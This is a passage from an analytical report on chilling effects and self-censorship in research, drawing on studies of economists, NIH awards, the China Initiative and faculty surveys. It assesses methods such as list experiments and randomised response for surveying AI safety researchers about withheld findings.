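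Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 Austrian students, most of them women, either facts about data collection or ways to protect their privacy. Neither lesson significantly changed the students' behaviour, and those who learned the facts reported less of a chilling effect over time. This seems to conflict with the Swiss experiment, but explaining how companies collect data may reassure people, unlike a story about its misuse.

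In a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, 70.7% thought the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, but 89.1% said they had not changed what they did online. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* notes that people may lie in surveys, and respondents who suspected surveillance had an obvious reason to.

### From anonymous readers to named researchers

None of these studies observed a researcher deciding whether to publish. Even a slight worry might put someone off reading a Wikipedia article, because they lose only a few minutes of reading, while a researcher who withholds a finding loses months of work and the credit for it, and so should be harder to deter. But researchers also have more to fear, because a company can sue the people named on a critical paper, whereas Penney found no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia. The drop in page views therefore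 can't be used to estimate the effect on AI safety research, or even to set a minimum for it.

Writers are a closer match than readers to researchers deciding whether to publish. One Wikipedia editor told Andrea Forte and colleagues (2017) about holding back sensitive additions to the page on Snowden because "I thought the name may be traced back to me in some way". In a 2014 survey by PEN, a writers' organisation, 34% of writers in free countries said they had avoided a topic for fear of government surveillance or had seriously considered doing so. Penney's declaration cites this figure, which doesn't separate the two groups.

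Anonymous users can also protect themselves without giving up the activity, by changing search engine or tightening their privacy settings. A researcher could publish under a pseudonym, but would struggle to use the paper in a job application, and colleagues might guess the author from the subject and methods.

The finding about other people's legal trouble may apply better to AI safety researchers. In Penney's 2017 survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, people also said they would hold back if someone in their social network received a legal threat. AI safety researchers who work on similar problems often know one another, so news of a legal threat could spread quickly among them.

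Interrupted time series would also be harder to use on research papers than on web traffic. Readers can respond to a news story the same day, but a paper that appears in June may reflect a decision made a year earlier, which blurs any break in the trend. Monthly counts would also be much smaller. If a field published ten negative safety findings in an average month, a month with seven or thirteen would be unremarkable, and a 20% drop would be easy to miss.

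Research has an equivalent of the problem with phones. If AI researchers started to report failures in blog posts instead of conference papers, the number of papers reporting failures would fall even though nobody had withheld anything.

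## The published record of research under political pressure

Research papers are more direct evidence of chilling than page views, because each one reflects a researcher's choice of what to study and say. But a count of papers before and after a threat proves little by itself. In *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research*, Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues (2026) counted software engineering papers related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the Trump administration began to remove from federal programmes in January 2025. Google Scholar listed about 36,700 such papers for 2024 and 33,000 for 2025, a fall of 10% after several years of growth. Political pressure may be the cause, but the count would also have fallen if Google Scholar had not yet added the last papers of 2025, or if researchers had published less on every subject.

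Difference-in-differences deals with such problems by subtracting the change in a group that had less to fear. The most detailed study of this kind is about economists.

### The flagged words

In early 2025 US agencies began to screen research grants under new executive orders, and news reports revealed lists of words that the agencies were flagging in grant documents and applications. One compilation has 197 terms, including plainly political ones such as "gender identity" and "climate crisis" and others, such as "status" and "historically", that appear in all kinds of research. Nobody banned the words from research papers, and researchers did not automatically lose a grant for using one. But by January 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large funder of US research, had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants.

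*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines whether economists then avoided these words in their own papers. Economics suits the question because about 20% of its papers circulate as working papers before journal review, compared with about 4% of research articles across science. A working paper's date is therefore fairly close to when it was written. The study covers 28,081 working papers posted between January 2020 and June 2026.

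The researchers ranked US universities by the share of their research funding that comes from the federal government and split them at the median. They counted a US paper as exposed if at least half of its authors worked at universities above the median. This gave 7,621 exposed papers and 7,401 less exposed ones.

Many flagged words have other meanings in economics, where "equity" often means shares in a company and "race" can mean a contest. The researchers therefore used a language model to classify the context of every flagged word in each abstract. They checked its classifications against the subject codes that authors give their own papers. Of the papers that the model placed under gender, 35% carried the code for the economics of gender, compared with 0.3% of the rest. The main outcome is whether an abstract contains at least one flagged word in the context of gender, race or the environment.

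The table shows how the method turns four percentages into one estimate. The percentages are invented, but they fit the study's main result and the average it reports for each group over the whole period.

| Papers with a flagged word in a sensitive context | Before 2025 | From 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 12.5% | 11.0% | −1.5 points |
| Less exposed | 12.5% | 13.5% | +1.0 point |
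| Exposed minus less exposed | 0 | −2.5 points | **−2.5 points** |

The exposed share fell by 1.5 points over time. The trend among less exposed papers suggests that interest in these subjects was growing, and that without the pressure the exposed share would have risen by 1.0 point to 13.5%. The estimated effect is therefore −1.5 − 1.0, or −2.5 points, which combines the observed fall with the growth that did not occur. The study's regression does the same subtraction and also adjusts for where each paper appeared and how much economics research its authors' universities produce.

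The actual estimate is also a fall of 2.5 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). A simpler version, which pools all the papers from before 2025 and all those from after, gives a fall of 2.7 points (p = 0.025). The fall is large in relative terms, about a fifth of the papers one would expect, but small in absolute terms. From 2025 onwards, 193 exposed papers used a flagged word about gender or race and 44 used one about the environment, so the estimate amounts to roughly 50 missing papers.

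Nobody can observe whether the two groups would otherwise have moved together, but the earlier years provide some evidence that they would have. Between 2020 and 2024 their shares crossed repeatedly, with no lasting gap. The researchers also shuffled the "exposed" label at random among universities 100,000 times, and 4.5% of the shuffles produced an estimate as large as the real one.

### How firm the estimate is

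The estimated size of the effect has changed substantially between versions of the paper. In February 2026, Rohner and colleagues reported a fall of 7.5 points, three times the later figure. That version used 14,412 papers from two series and measured exposure only by a university's dependence on the NSF. In July the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A natural experiment in economics* (2026), still reported differences by authors' gender and ethnicity. The November version, with more papers and a broader measure of exposure, finds no strong evidence of such differences. The direction of the effect is the same in all versions, but its exact size is too unsettled to base policy on.

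The fall also disappears when flagged words are counted regardless of meaning. The share of exposed papers with any flagged word in the abstract fell by only 0.2 points relative to the others. Rohner and colleagues argue that technical uses of the words mask the change in sensitive ones, which is plausible, since an economist who deletes "women" but keeps "status" still has a flagged word in the abstract. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 3.3, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the main result. In another check that needs no language model, the share of papers that use flagged words most densely in the full text fell by 2.0 points among exposed papers, though this too could be chance (p = 0.097).

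A more serious doubt is whether individual authors changed what they published, since the main estimate compares papers that different people may have written before and after. The study therefore also follows individual authors. When it classifies each author by their own university before 2025, the fall is only 1.2 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.22). When it classifies each of an author's papers by the universities of the whole team, the fall returns to 2.7 points (p = 0.047).

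The gap matters because authors choose their teams. An economist could move a sensitive project to colleagues at safer universities without abandoning it, and the study would record a fall at the exposed universities. The researchers found no significant change in how often authors worked with exposed teams overall, but sensitive projects could still have moved to other teams. The estimate based on each author's own university is the better test of whether people exposed to the pressure wrote differently, and it is inconclusive.

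It may also be too low, because peer influence could have frightened economists at less exposed universities as well. Comparison with British economists offers a check on this. Relative to them, US authors at exposed universities used flagged words in sensitive contexts 3.4 points less often after 2024, and those at less exposed universities 2.3 points less often, although only the first figure is statistically significant. That pattern would fit a nationwide chill. But when the study compares papers instead of authors, papers from less exposed universities show no change relative to British ones.

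### Fear or lost money

Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains the fall in economists' writing on these subjects better than cancelled government grants do. Only 17.7% of US papers in the study acknowledge any federal funding, and the fall was still 2.2 points after the researchers removed those papers. The government also has no control over working papers.

The estimate of 2.2 points is not statistically significant, so the claim depends on its similarity to the main estimate. That similarity makes it unlikely that cancelled grants explain the whole fall. It is weaker evidence against concern about future grants, since economists without federal money may well hope to apply for some. Economists who avoid certain words to protect a later application are still responding to a feared penalty, but their fear is narrower than a general fear of political attack, and a promise about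 grants might end it.

Universities may have applied pressure too. Many closed diversity offices or removed DEI language from their websites, and some deans may have given advice in private. Controlling for the public steps barely changes the estimate. However, about 95% of the observations on authors at exposed universities come from institutions that had taken at least one such step, so there are few others to compare them with. Private advice would not appear in the data. The evidence on university finances is clearer. Economists did not further reduce sensitive content after their university announced a hiring freeze, layoffs or cuts to doctoral admissions.

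Rohner and colleagues also ask whether economists changed their subjects or only their vocabulary. About half of the fall (1.5 of the 2.7 points) comes from papers whose main research question concerns gender, race or the environment, which suggests that economists did more than remove incidental words, though neither half is statistically significant. The researchers looked for main questions only in papers with a flagged word, so an economist who kept the subject but deleted every flagged word from the abstract would seem to have abandoned it.

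To get round this, the researchers had the model classify the topic of every abstract without reference to the list. Use of flagged words about the environment fell by 1.0 point at exposed universities, but coverage of the topic changed by only 0.1 points. Research on global warming is easy to describe without writing "climate crisis", and before 2025 only a quarter of environmental papers used a flagged environmental word. Papers on gender or race have fewer synonyms available, and 85% of them used a flagged word. For these subjects, use of flagged words fell by 1.8 points and coverage of the topic by 1.0, but neither change is statistically significant. The study therefore gives better evidence that economists avoided words than that they avoided topics.

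The decline grew between 2025 and 2026. This could mean that some economists switched topics, because a new subject may take a year or more to reach a working paper, while an author can reword an abstract in an afternoon. It could equally mean that more economists learned which words to avoid.

The study found no difference between senior and junior economists. If fear of penalties drove the response, people without secure jobs would be expected to respond more strongly. Rohner and colleagues suggest that younger scholars may also care more about these subjects, and that senior ones have research groups to fund. Both may be true, but together they could explain almost any result.

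### When the wording changes and the funding continues

*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows more directly how wording in medical research can change without the author's choice. In March 2025 the NIH told its staff to review awards before releasing money. If a project did not support DEI activities but its documents contained "DEI language", staff were to ask for a version without it. A federal court struck down the instructions in June 2025, but many award summaries had changed by the end of the fiscal year. The study compared the summaries of 37,790 awards that continued from 2024 into 2025. Of the 5,461 that had contained at least one term from a list the NIH later used for screening, 40% lost every such term, compared with fewer than one in a thousand the year before.

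These edits altered the government's statistics. The NIH reports its spending to Congress in more than 300 categories, and software assigns projects to them based on the text of each award. In the category for research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities, 99.4% of continuing projects with unchanged summaries stayed in the category. Only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group stayed in it, although they kept their funding. The category's total fell by $554 million in the awards that the researchers analysed. About a fifth of that came from projects whose summaries had been edited in this way, but the published totals make the whole drop look like a decline in research.

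It is harder to tell whether the research itself changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a group's name. In 49 cases the edit changed a stated aim or another part of the study concerning the group, and in 20 it changed only the wording. Because scientists may not do exactly what a summary says, Xie, Zhang and Wang also checked the public register of clinical trials, which the NIH review did not govern. Of the trials linked to a summary that had dropped a name, 4.5% stopped early, compared with 2.5% where the summary was unchanged, a difference that could be due to chance. Trials also dropped the group from their eligibility rules more often when the summary had dropped it (7 of 45 trials, against 5 of 105), but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

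None of this is clear evidence of self-censorship. The NIH required the edits before it would release money, and the records do not show whether scientists or officials wrote the new text. Even the scientists in Kempner's survey who removed "red flag" words said that NIH staff had often recommended it.

Journals can have a similar influence. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues describe European researchers who submitted a paper on DEI to a software engineering journal with a US publisher. The editor asked them to soften several passages, including a mention of "gender identity", because of an executive order that did not govern what journals print. The researchers refused and published the paper elsewhere. If they had agreed, anyone studying only the published text would have taken the softer wording as the researchers' own choice.

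Certain words can therefore become less common because of an editor, a funder or an author who is afraid to use them. To tell whether the research itself has also changed, researchers need a record that the pressure did not affect, such as the trials register in the case of the NIH awards.

### The China Initiative

Word lists threaten researchers' funding. The closest precedent for threatening them with prosecution is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned scientists who had failed to declare Chinese affiliations or income while receiving federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. One was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts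 Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

The NIH began its own investigations in August 2018, which reached at least 214 scientists, mostly over ties to China. The Justice Department retired the name "China Initiative" in February 2022. *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial published the next day, objected that the department was not closing any of its 2,000 open cases.

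Many researchers who were not under investigation were also afraid. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, and faculty in engineering and computer science were especially likely to say so.

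Of the 445 people who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability if they made a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. These reasons closely fit Schauer's account of legal error.

The percentages are probably too high. There was no list of all Chinese-origin scientists from which to draw a random sample, and the survey was done for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's case, so frightened people may have been keener to answer, as Xie, Lin and colleagues warn. The survey also measured intentions, not actual moves. Xie, Lin and colleagues found that more Chinese-origin scientists had moved back to China after 2018, but the number had been rising for years and remained very small relative to the number who stayed.

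Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, used difference-in-differences to examine what US life scientists published. They compared 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had collaborated only with colleagues in other foreign countries.

| Average citations per scientist to a year's papers | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change |
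|---|---|---|---|
| Had collaborated with China | 383.8 | 147.4 | −61.6% |
| Had collaborated only with other countries | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58.0% |

Citations fell steeply in both groups because newer papers have had less time to attract them. If citations had fallen at the same rate for scientists with Chinese ties as for the others, those scientists would have averaged about 161 citations in the later period instead of 147, which is about 9% fewer. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss at 10.5%. The number of papers in life sciences fell by only 2.1%.

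Percentages matter here because the scientists with Chinese ties started with many more citations. Subtracting the raw counts would give a fall of 236 citations in their group and 66 in the other, which would suggest that the investigations had reduced each scientist's citations by 170. Most of that difference comes from the higher starting level. The same problem would arise in comparing a large AI safety group with a small one.

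Fear was only one cause of the loss of citations. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who described reduced NIH funding and difficulty recruiting students from China, as well as reluctance to start new projects with Chinese colleagues. The pandemic also disrupted work with China, although the gap had begun to open in 2019.

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared researchers in China who had worked closely with US co-authors to others who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, citations to the researchers with US ties fell by 6% relative to the others, and their papers in leading journals fell by about 9%. The most productive researchers lost the most. These scientists may have lost partners without being afraid themselves, so the result is better evidence of the harm from broken collaborations than of a chilling effect.

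Aghion and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey by Lee and Li, in which 16% of US scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, given by 61% of this group, was that they wanted to keep their distance from Chinese colleagues because of the initiative.

The parallel with AI safety is only partial, because the government went after scientists for their connections and paperwork, regardless of what their research found. A biologist who feared the initiative had a reason to drop a co-author or avoid a grant, but no particular reason to hide a result. The episode shows that a small number of prosecutions can unsettle a much larger group, including people with secure jobs, but it is little help in estimating how often people under such pressure withhold findings.

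### What published text can reveal

All these studies measure words, topics, papers and citations that appeared in print or in public records. With a suitable comparison group, they can detect a subject that researchers have begun to avoid, but they cannot detect a finding that someone made and then withheld.

Suppose an economist finds that banks charge Black borrowers more than similar white borrowers, but publishes only the average interest rate. The result would look like any other paper on lending. It would count towards a fall in papers about race, but so would a paper by someone who never examined race. One result from Rohner and colleagues may reflect this kind of omission, since papers from exposed universities became about 3% shorter. That could be chance (p = 0.10), but they note that authors may have removed short sections, such as those on differences between demographic groups.

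Withheld findings would be even harder to detect in AI safety, because good and bad results are often described in the same words. An abstract about testing a model for deception uses much the same words whether the model passed or failed. If researchers published only the passes, a count of particular words might not change. A reader could instead record whether each result was good or bad, but a shift towards good results might still mean that the models had improved. To learn that an author had left out a known failure, the reader would need an earlier draft, a record of the original tests or an honest answer from the author.

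## Surveys of researchers, and how to ask about self-censorship

Surveys are the usual way to seek honest answers from authors about self-censorship. Since 2024, several organisations have asked American academics whether they hold back in their work, and between a fifth and almost half said they do, depending on the question. None of these surveys concerned AI safety, but they help in deciding what to ask AI researchers and show how easily the answers can mislead.

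### What academics report

*Silence in the Classroom* (2024), a survey led by Nathan Honeycutt for the free-speech organisation FIRE, covered faculty at 55 US colleges and universities before the political pressures of 2025 began. Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days* (2025) drew on a poll of political scientists. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* covered researchers in all fields at institutions that award at least a bachelor's degree.

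In January 2026 SciOPS, a survey panel at Arizona State University, questioned scientists at 131 universities. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, a Techdirt article by two SciOPS researchers, describes the results. *Ahead of Midterms, Faculty Report Self-Censoring on DEI, Politics* (Whitford, 2026) presents the newest figures, which come from the news site Inside Higher Ed and the firm Hanover Research.

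| Survey | When | Answers | Response rate | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 2024 | 6,269 | – | Recently toned down their writing for fear of controversy | 35% |
| Bright Line Watch | 21–28 April 2025 | 760 | – | Are refraining from researching and publishing on certain topics | 20% |
| Ithaka S+R | 22 September–17 November 2025 | 4,003 | 3.0% | Avoided certain topics in the past five years because of state law or policy | 20% |
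| Techdirt (SciOPS survey) | January 2026 | 280 | – | Reframed research topics since January 2025, fearing consequences for work or career | Almost half |
| | | | | Abandoned plans on at least one topic, for the same reason | More than a third |
| Whitford (Inside Higher Ed survey) | 21 September–8 October 2026 | 1,665 | 1.7% | Are holding back from researching or publishing on topics they would otherwise pursue | 24% |

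The questions in the table are mostly about topics, and none covers whether the respondent withheld a finding. A political scientist who never started a study of deportations and one who finished the study but never published it would both tick the Bright Line Watch option. The difference matters a good deal for AI safety, because when a finding is withheld, somebody already knows about the danger.

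The FIRE question also covers ordinary tact. An AI researcher who changes "reckless" to "inadequate" in a paper on a company's testing has toned down the writing, perhaps to avoid controversy, but readers still learn that the testing was poor. FIRE contrasts its 35% with the 9% who said the same in the McCarthy era, when anti-communist investigators pursued academics. The 9% comes from a 1955 study by Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens, who interviewed only social scientists, and did so in person. FIRE surveyed all fields with a questionnaire, and people may admit less to an interviewer. "Controversy" can also mean anger from students or colleagues, so the comparison does not show that fear of the government has quadrupled.

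FIRE's other results suggest that caution spreads well beyond those who face a penalty. FIRE (2024) found that 14% of faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching, research, talks or other speech, while 27% felt unable to speak freely.

Bright Line Watch better separated fear from tact by asking people who had refrained from something what worried them. Of all respondents, 61% had refrained from at least one of four activities. Of those, 64% cited harassment, 48% professional consequences such as losing a job, 26% legal sanctions and 16% social consequences such as exclusion from events. About 16% of all respondents (26% of 61%) therefore held back at least partly for fear of legal sanctions. But this 16% can't be taken as the share who changed their research for legal reasons, because the question covered all four activities together and far more people refrained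 from public comments, such as posts on social media (55%), than from research.

### Feelings, plans and acts

One survey can support several different figures for the effect of the same laws, partly because people can feel less free without changing what they do. In the 21 states with laws that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender, 48% of Ithaka S+R's respondents said that such laws limited their academic freedom in research, but only 29% had avoided a topic. Ithaka S+R also reports that 66% of respondents at public institutions in these states had suffered in their "choice of research topics and/or freedom of inquiry". It counted anyone who agreed with at least one of four statements, two of which were about applying for other jobs.

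Plans are even weaker evidence. Nearly two-thirds of the SciOPS respondents appeared to be considering another career option, which included retirement. Kempner counted actual career changes about three years after the political attack on NIH grants and found four among 82 scientists. One had left academic research, another had moved abroad and two had taken jobs with guaranteed salaries, according to Scientific American's *If you study prostitutes, would you tell the NIH?*. The gap between the two surveys is a reason to ask about both plans and actual career changes, but it doesn't measure how many people fail to act on their plans, because the attack Kempner studied was much milder than the 2025 cuts, and every scientist kept their grant.

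A yes-or-no question can also miss a mixed reaction. About 10% of Kempner's respondents said the controversy had made them more committed to finishing their research, and according to Medical Xpress (2008), some of them had also censored themselves. For example, a scientist can delete "needle-exchange" from a grant application and also work harder on the study. The same person can therefore show both reactance and self-censorship, which theorists tend to treat as alternatives.

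Respondents may also blame the wrong cause. Ithaka S+R asked whether state law had made respondents avoid a topic, and 20% of all respondents said yes, compared with 29% in the states with restrictive laws. Unless more than two-thirds of respondents worked in those states, some people elsewhere must also have said yes. They may have moved recently, had a different state policy in mind, or been worried about the federal government and chosen the closest available answer.

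A single survey cannot show what people did before the pressure began. Bright Line Watch tried to get round this by asking political scientists how much academic freedom they would have reported if the events since 20 January 2025 had not happened. For research, 22% gave answers implying a loss of freedom, 2% a gain and 76% no change. This method is quick and cheap, but it relies on people being able to imagine what they would have thought had those events not happened, and those angry at the government may remember the past as freer than it was.

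Repeating the same question over time is a safer way to measure change. *Academic Self-Censorship Under Trump* (Lynch and Telhami, 2025) describes the eighth wave of a survey of Middle East scholars that reuses questions from earlier waves. This wave had 614 respondents between 31 January and 19 February 2025, before the full scale of the new pressure on universities was apparent. Conditions had already been bad for most of these scholars under President Biden, so researchers who started a survey in 2025 might have attributed existing caution to the new government. The 20% in Bright Line Watch's poll and the 24% in Inside Higher Ed's cannot show a trend either, although the questions are almost the same, because Bright Line Watch polled political scientists and Inside Higher Ed polled faculty in general.

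### Who is most affected

An average can hide a strong effect on a small group. In Germany, most researchers in a representative survey considered academic freedom secure, while in another study most of those working on the Middle East said that they censored themselves. *When Research Becomes Cautious*, from Humboldt University of Berlin, cites both results. They are compatible because few researchers in Germany work on the Middle East. Similarly, a survey of everyone in AI could find little fear even if most people who test commercial models were afraid to publish.

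Immigration status seems to matter a great deal, but the evidence is limited. In Bright Line Watch's poll, 78% of respondents who were not US citizens refrained from public comments, compared with 55% of all respondents. Among respondents who held back in some way, 75% of non-citizens cited their immigration, residency or citizenship status, compared with 45% of naturalised citizens and 2% of those born as citizens.

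Non-citizens made up only 2% of the people who gave their citizenship, or about 15 respondents. With so few, the true value behind the 78% figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 53% to 92%, a range that includes the overall average of 55%. The contrast in reasons is more convincing, because the gap between 75% and 2% is so large and the naturalised group, which was bigger at 6% of respondents, showed the same pattern. The poll cannot provide a usable estimate of how many non-citizens changed their research. A survey of AI researchers would have to recruit many more non-citizens, who have the strongest reasons not to reply.

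Job security made surprisingly little difference. Whitford reports similar results for tenured, tenure-track and non-tenure-track faculty on every question about self-censorship. Rohner and colleagues also found that senior economists avoided flagged words as much as junior ones. Tenure protects a salary, but it does not prevent online harassment or guarantee a laboratory's funding.

### Who answers

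Inside Higher Ed and Hanover Research emailed 100,296 faculty members and received 1,665 full or partial responses. They give a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, which is the sampling error for 1,665 people picked at random. But more than 98% of those invited did not take part, and the margin does not account for how they differ from those who did.

The possible error is large. About 400 of the 1,665 respondents said they were holding back in research. If such people were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, because the subject mattered to them, weighting for this would reduce the 400 to 133. The true share would then be 133 out of 1,398, or about 10%. If fear made them only a third as likely to reply, the 400 would be weighted up to 1,200, and the true share would be 49%. The survey doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

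A higher response rate narrows this range, but often leaves it wide. *'Chilling Effect'* (Cox, 2008) reports that Kempner approached 157 scientists and 82 completed the survey. Fourteen of the 82 (17%) had dropped studies or not renewed them. The true share among all 157 could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the 75 nonrespondents had done so, to 57%, if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but Kempner's result came with a warning that the most anxious scientists may have been the ones who did not respond.

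Something similar may have happened in a survey of US government scientists. In February and March 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and Iowa State University wrote to more than 63,000 federal staff. Only 6.9% replied, whereas the group's earlier surveys typically had response rates of 15–20%. *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists* (Carter, 2018) lists fear among the possible reasons. Each respondent had a unique identifier, which the organisers deleted before preparing the results, but they heard that the identifier alone put some people off. Managers in parts of two agencies had also emailed staff to discourage them from taking part.

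The survey had changed, so the fall in responses is not a measure of fear. It covered 16 agencies, where earlier ones had covered at most four, and some staff lists lacked job titles, so invitations went to many people who were not scientists. Carter also argues that low response rates do less damage than people assume, citing a study in which a survey that ran for five days and reached 25% of its sample gave much the same results as one that ran for weeks and reached 50%. That is much less reassuring if people fail to reply because of what the survey is meant to measure, rather than because they are busy.

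SciOPS avoided part of the problem by randomly sampling a standing panel of scientists, who know the organisers and have answered earlier surveys. But the scientists chose whether to join the panel, and with 280 answers, a figure near 50% has a margin of sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way.

### The missing survey of AI researchers

AI researchers have answered large surveys, but on other subjects. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses to what they think is the largest survey of the field. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random sample of 99,516. The response rate was 7.6%. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 23% in industry or the public sector.

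The published results cover the risks and benefits of AI, training data, responsibility for harm and research priorities, but not whether respondents feel free to publish an unfavourable result or criticise a company. The closest finding is that most respondents thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, but this opinion about the field is little evidence of what any one person withholds. The survey ran in June and July 2024, so even a question about political pressure would have missed the events of 2025 and 2026.

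One result shows why surveys need to ask directly about self-censorship. When asked what worried them most about AI, about 2% of respondents in universities and research organisations named its effect on the environment, but almost nobody in companies did. Company staff may have avoided a subject that embarrasses their employers. They may equally have been less worried about it, or more worried about other issues, such as jobs and hype, which they mentioned more often.

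O'Donovan and colleagues recruited participants from a list of people who had posted papers. In a study of self-censorship, such a list would also miss anyone whose only results never appeared. It would include a researcher who published about image recognition in 2021 and withheld a finding about a chatbot in 2026, but not a newcomer who withheld their first result and left the field.

The general surveys of academics cannot fill this gap. Ithaka S+R's sample included 73 computer scientists, whose odds of having avoided a topic were 1.26 times those of social scientists after adjustment for race and gender. The plausible range is about 0.7 to 2.4 times, so computer scientists may have been less likely than social scientists to avoid a topic, or much more likely. They did not necessarily work on AI, let alone AI safety, and surveys of academics leave out everyone who tests AI systems outside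 a university. *2026 Faculty Survey* (Honeycutt, 2026) describes a new study at more than 400 US colleges and universities that will stay open until January 2027. It should include more computer scientists, but it will also leave out people who test AI systems outside universities.

### List experiments

Even people who reply may not tell the truth if they fear that someone could trace the answer. A list experiment lets them report a sensitive act without admitting to it. The organisers divide respondents at random into two groups and show both a list of harmless statements, such as:

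- I reviewed papers for a conference.
- I gave a talk abroad.
- I changed jobs.
- I published with a co-author from a company.

The second group's list has one more statement: "I left an unfavourable result out of a publication because I feared a penalty." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, the extra statement accounts for the difference of 0.2, so about 20% of respondents have left out such a result. A person who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two statements are true.

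The price is precision. With 1,000 respondents, 500 in each group, and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of true statements, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.124, or about ±12 percentage points

If the organisers simply asked all 1,000 people and 20% said yes, it would be:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) = 0.025, or ±2.5 percentage points

The list experiment would therefore put the true share between 8% and 32%. Most of this uncertainty comes from variation in how many of the harmless statements apply to each person, since some people give many talks and change jobs often. To match the direct question's precision, a list experiment would need about 25,000 respondents. A comparison of two equal groups, such as citizens and non-citizens, would be even less precise, with a margin of about ±25 points on the difference between them if the survey had 1,000 respondents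 in all.

The list can include two harmless statements of which exactly one is true of each respondent, such as "I work mainly in the United States" and "I work mainly outside the United States". This pair adds no variation to the counts, and reducing their standard deviation from 1 to 0.6 would cut the margin of error to about ±7 points. The pair also protects people for whom every other statement is true. Without it, anyone in the second group who answers "five" has admitted that the sensitive statement is true of them, so a cautious person in that position will answer "four". However, respondents might find the list odd and start to wonder about its purpose.

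Careless answers cause a subtler error. Respondents who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. If one respondent in ten does this, the difference between the groups rises by 0.05, so the estimated share of researchers who had withheld a result would be 5% even if nobody had.

### Randomised response

Randomised response hides each answer behind a throw of a die that only the respondent can see. Anyone who throws a 1 must say yes, anyone who throws a 6 must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. The organisers do not know who threw what, but they know the odds. If T is the true share, then:

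share saying yes = 1/6 + 2/3 × T

Suppose 30% say yes. The die accounts for about 16.7%, and the remaining 13.3% come from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so T is 13.3% ÷ (2/3), or 20%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about ±4.3 points, wider than for a direct question but far narrower than for the list experiment.

The protection is only partial. In this example, 56% of the people who say "yes" did withhold a result, compared with 20% of all respondents. No single answer proves whether someone withheld a result, but a "yes" makes it more likely that they did, and a researcher worried about a visa may notice that.

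Some people will therefore say no even when the die tells them to say yes. If a quarter of those who throw a 1 do this, and everyone else follows the rules, the share saying yes falls from 30% to about 26%, and the formula's estimate falls from 20% to 14%. Frightened people are the most likely to break the rule, so the error could be largest where fear is widespread, which is where the method is most needed.

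### Do indirect questions work?

Checking these methods requires a case where the truth is known. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared survey estimates with the official count from a 2011 referendum in Mississippi, in which voters rejected an anti-abortion measure. Because the state is conservative, some voters were reluctant to admit to having voted against it. Direct questions substantially underestimated the votes against, while the list experiment came closer and randomised response closer still.

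Höglinger and Jann (2018) later got less encouraging results in *More Is Not Always Better*. They had 6,505 people play online dice games in which players could cheat for money, then asked them whether they had cheated. Randomised response did no better than a direct question at getting the truth, and one variant wrongly counted a significant number of honest players as cheats.

The differences between the two studies make it hard to say which is the better guide for surveying AI researchers. Neither the Mississippi voters nor the dice players had much to lose, whereas a researcher who admits to hiding a safety failure might damage their career. That risk strengthens the case for a disguised question, but it also gives more reason to distrust the disguise. AI researchers would understand the arithmetic behind the method, which could make them more willing to follow the rules, or quicker to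 work out how much a "yes" reveals.

A list experiment has a wide margin of error, so it improves on a direct question only when enough people would answer the direct question falsely. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) pooled the list experiments then available and found that direct answers were typically wrong by less than 10 percentage points, and in some subjects hardly at all. With 1,000 respondents and a true share of about 20%, a list experiment will usually be more accurate than a direct question only if fear shifts the direct answers by more than about 6 points. With 300 respondents, a more realistic number for a specialised field, the shift would have to exceed 11 points. A survey of AI safety researchers would therefore do better with randomised response, or a direct question with strong protections for respondents, than with a list experiment.

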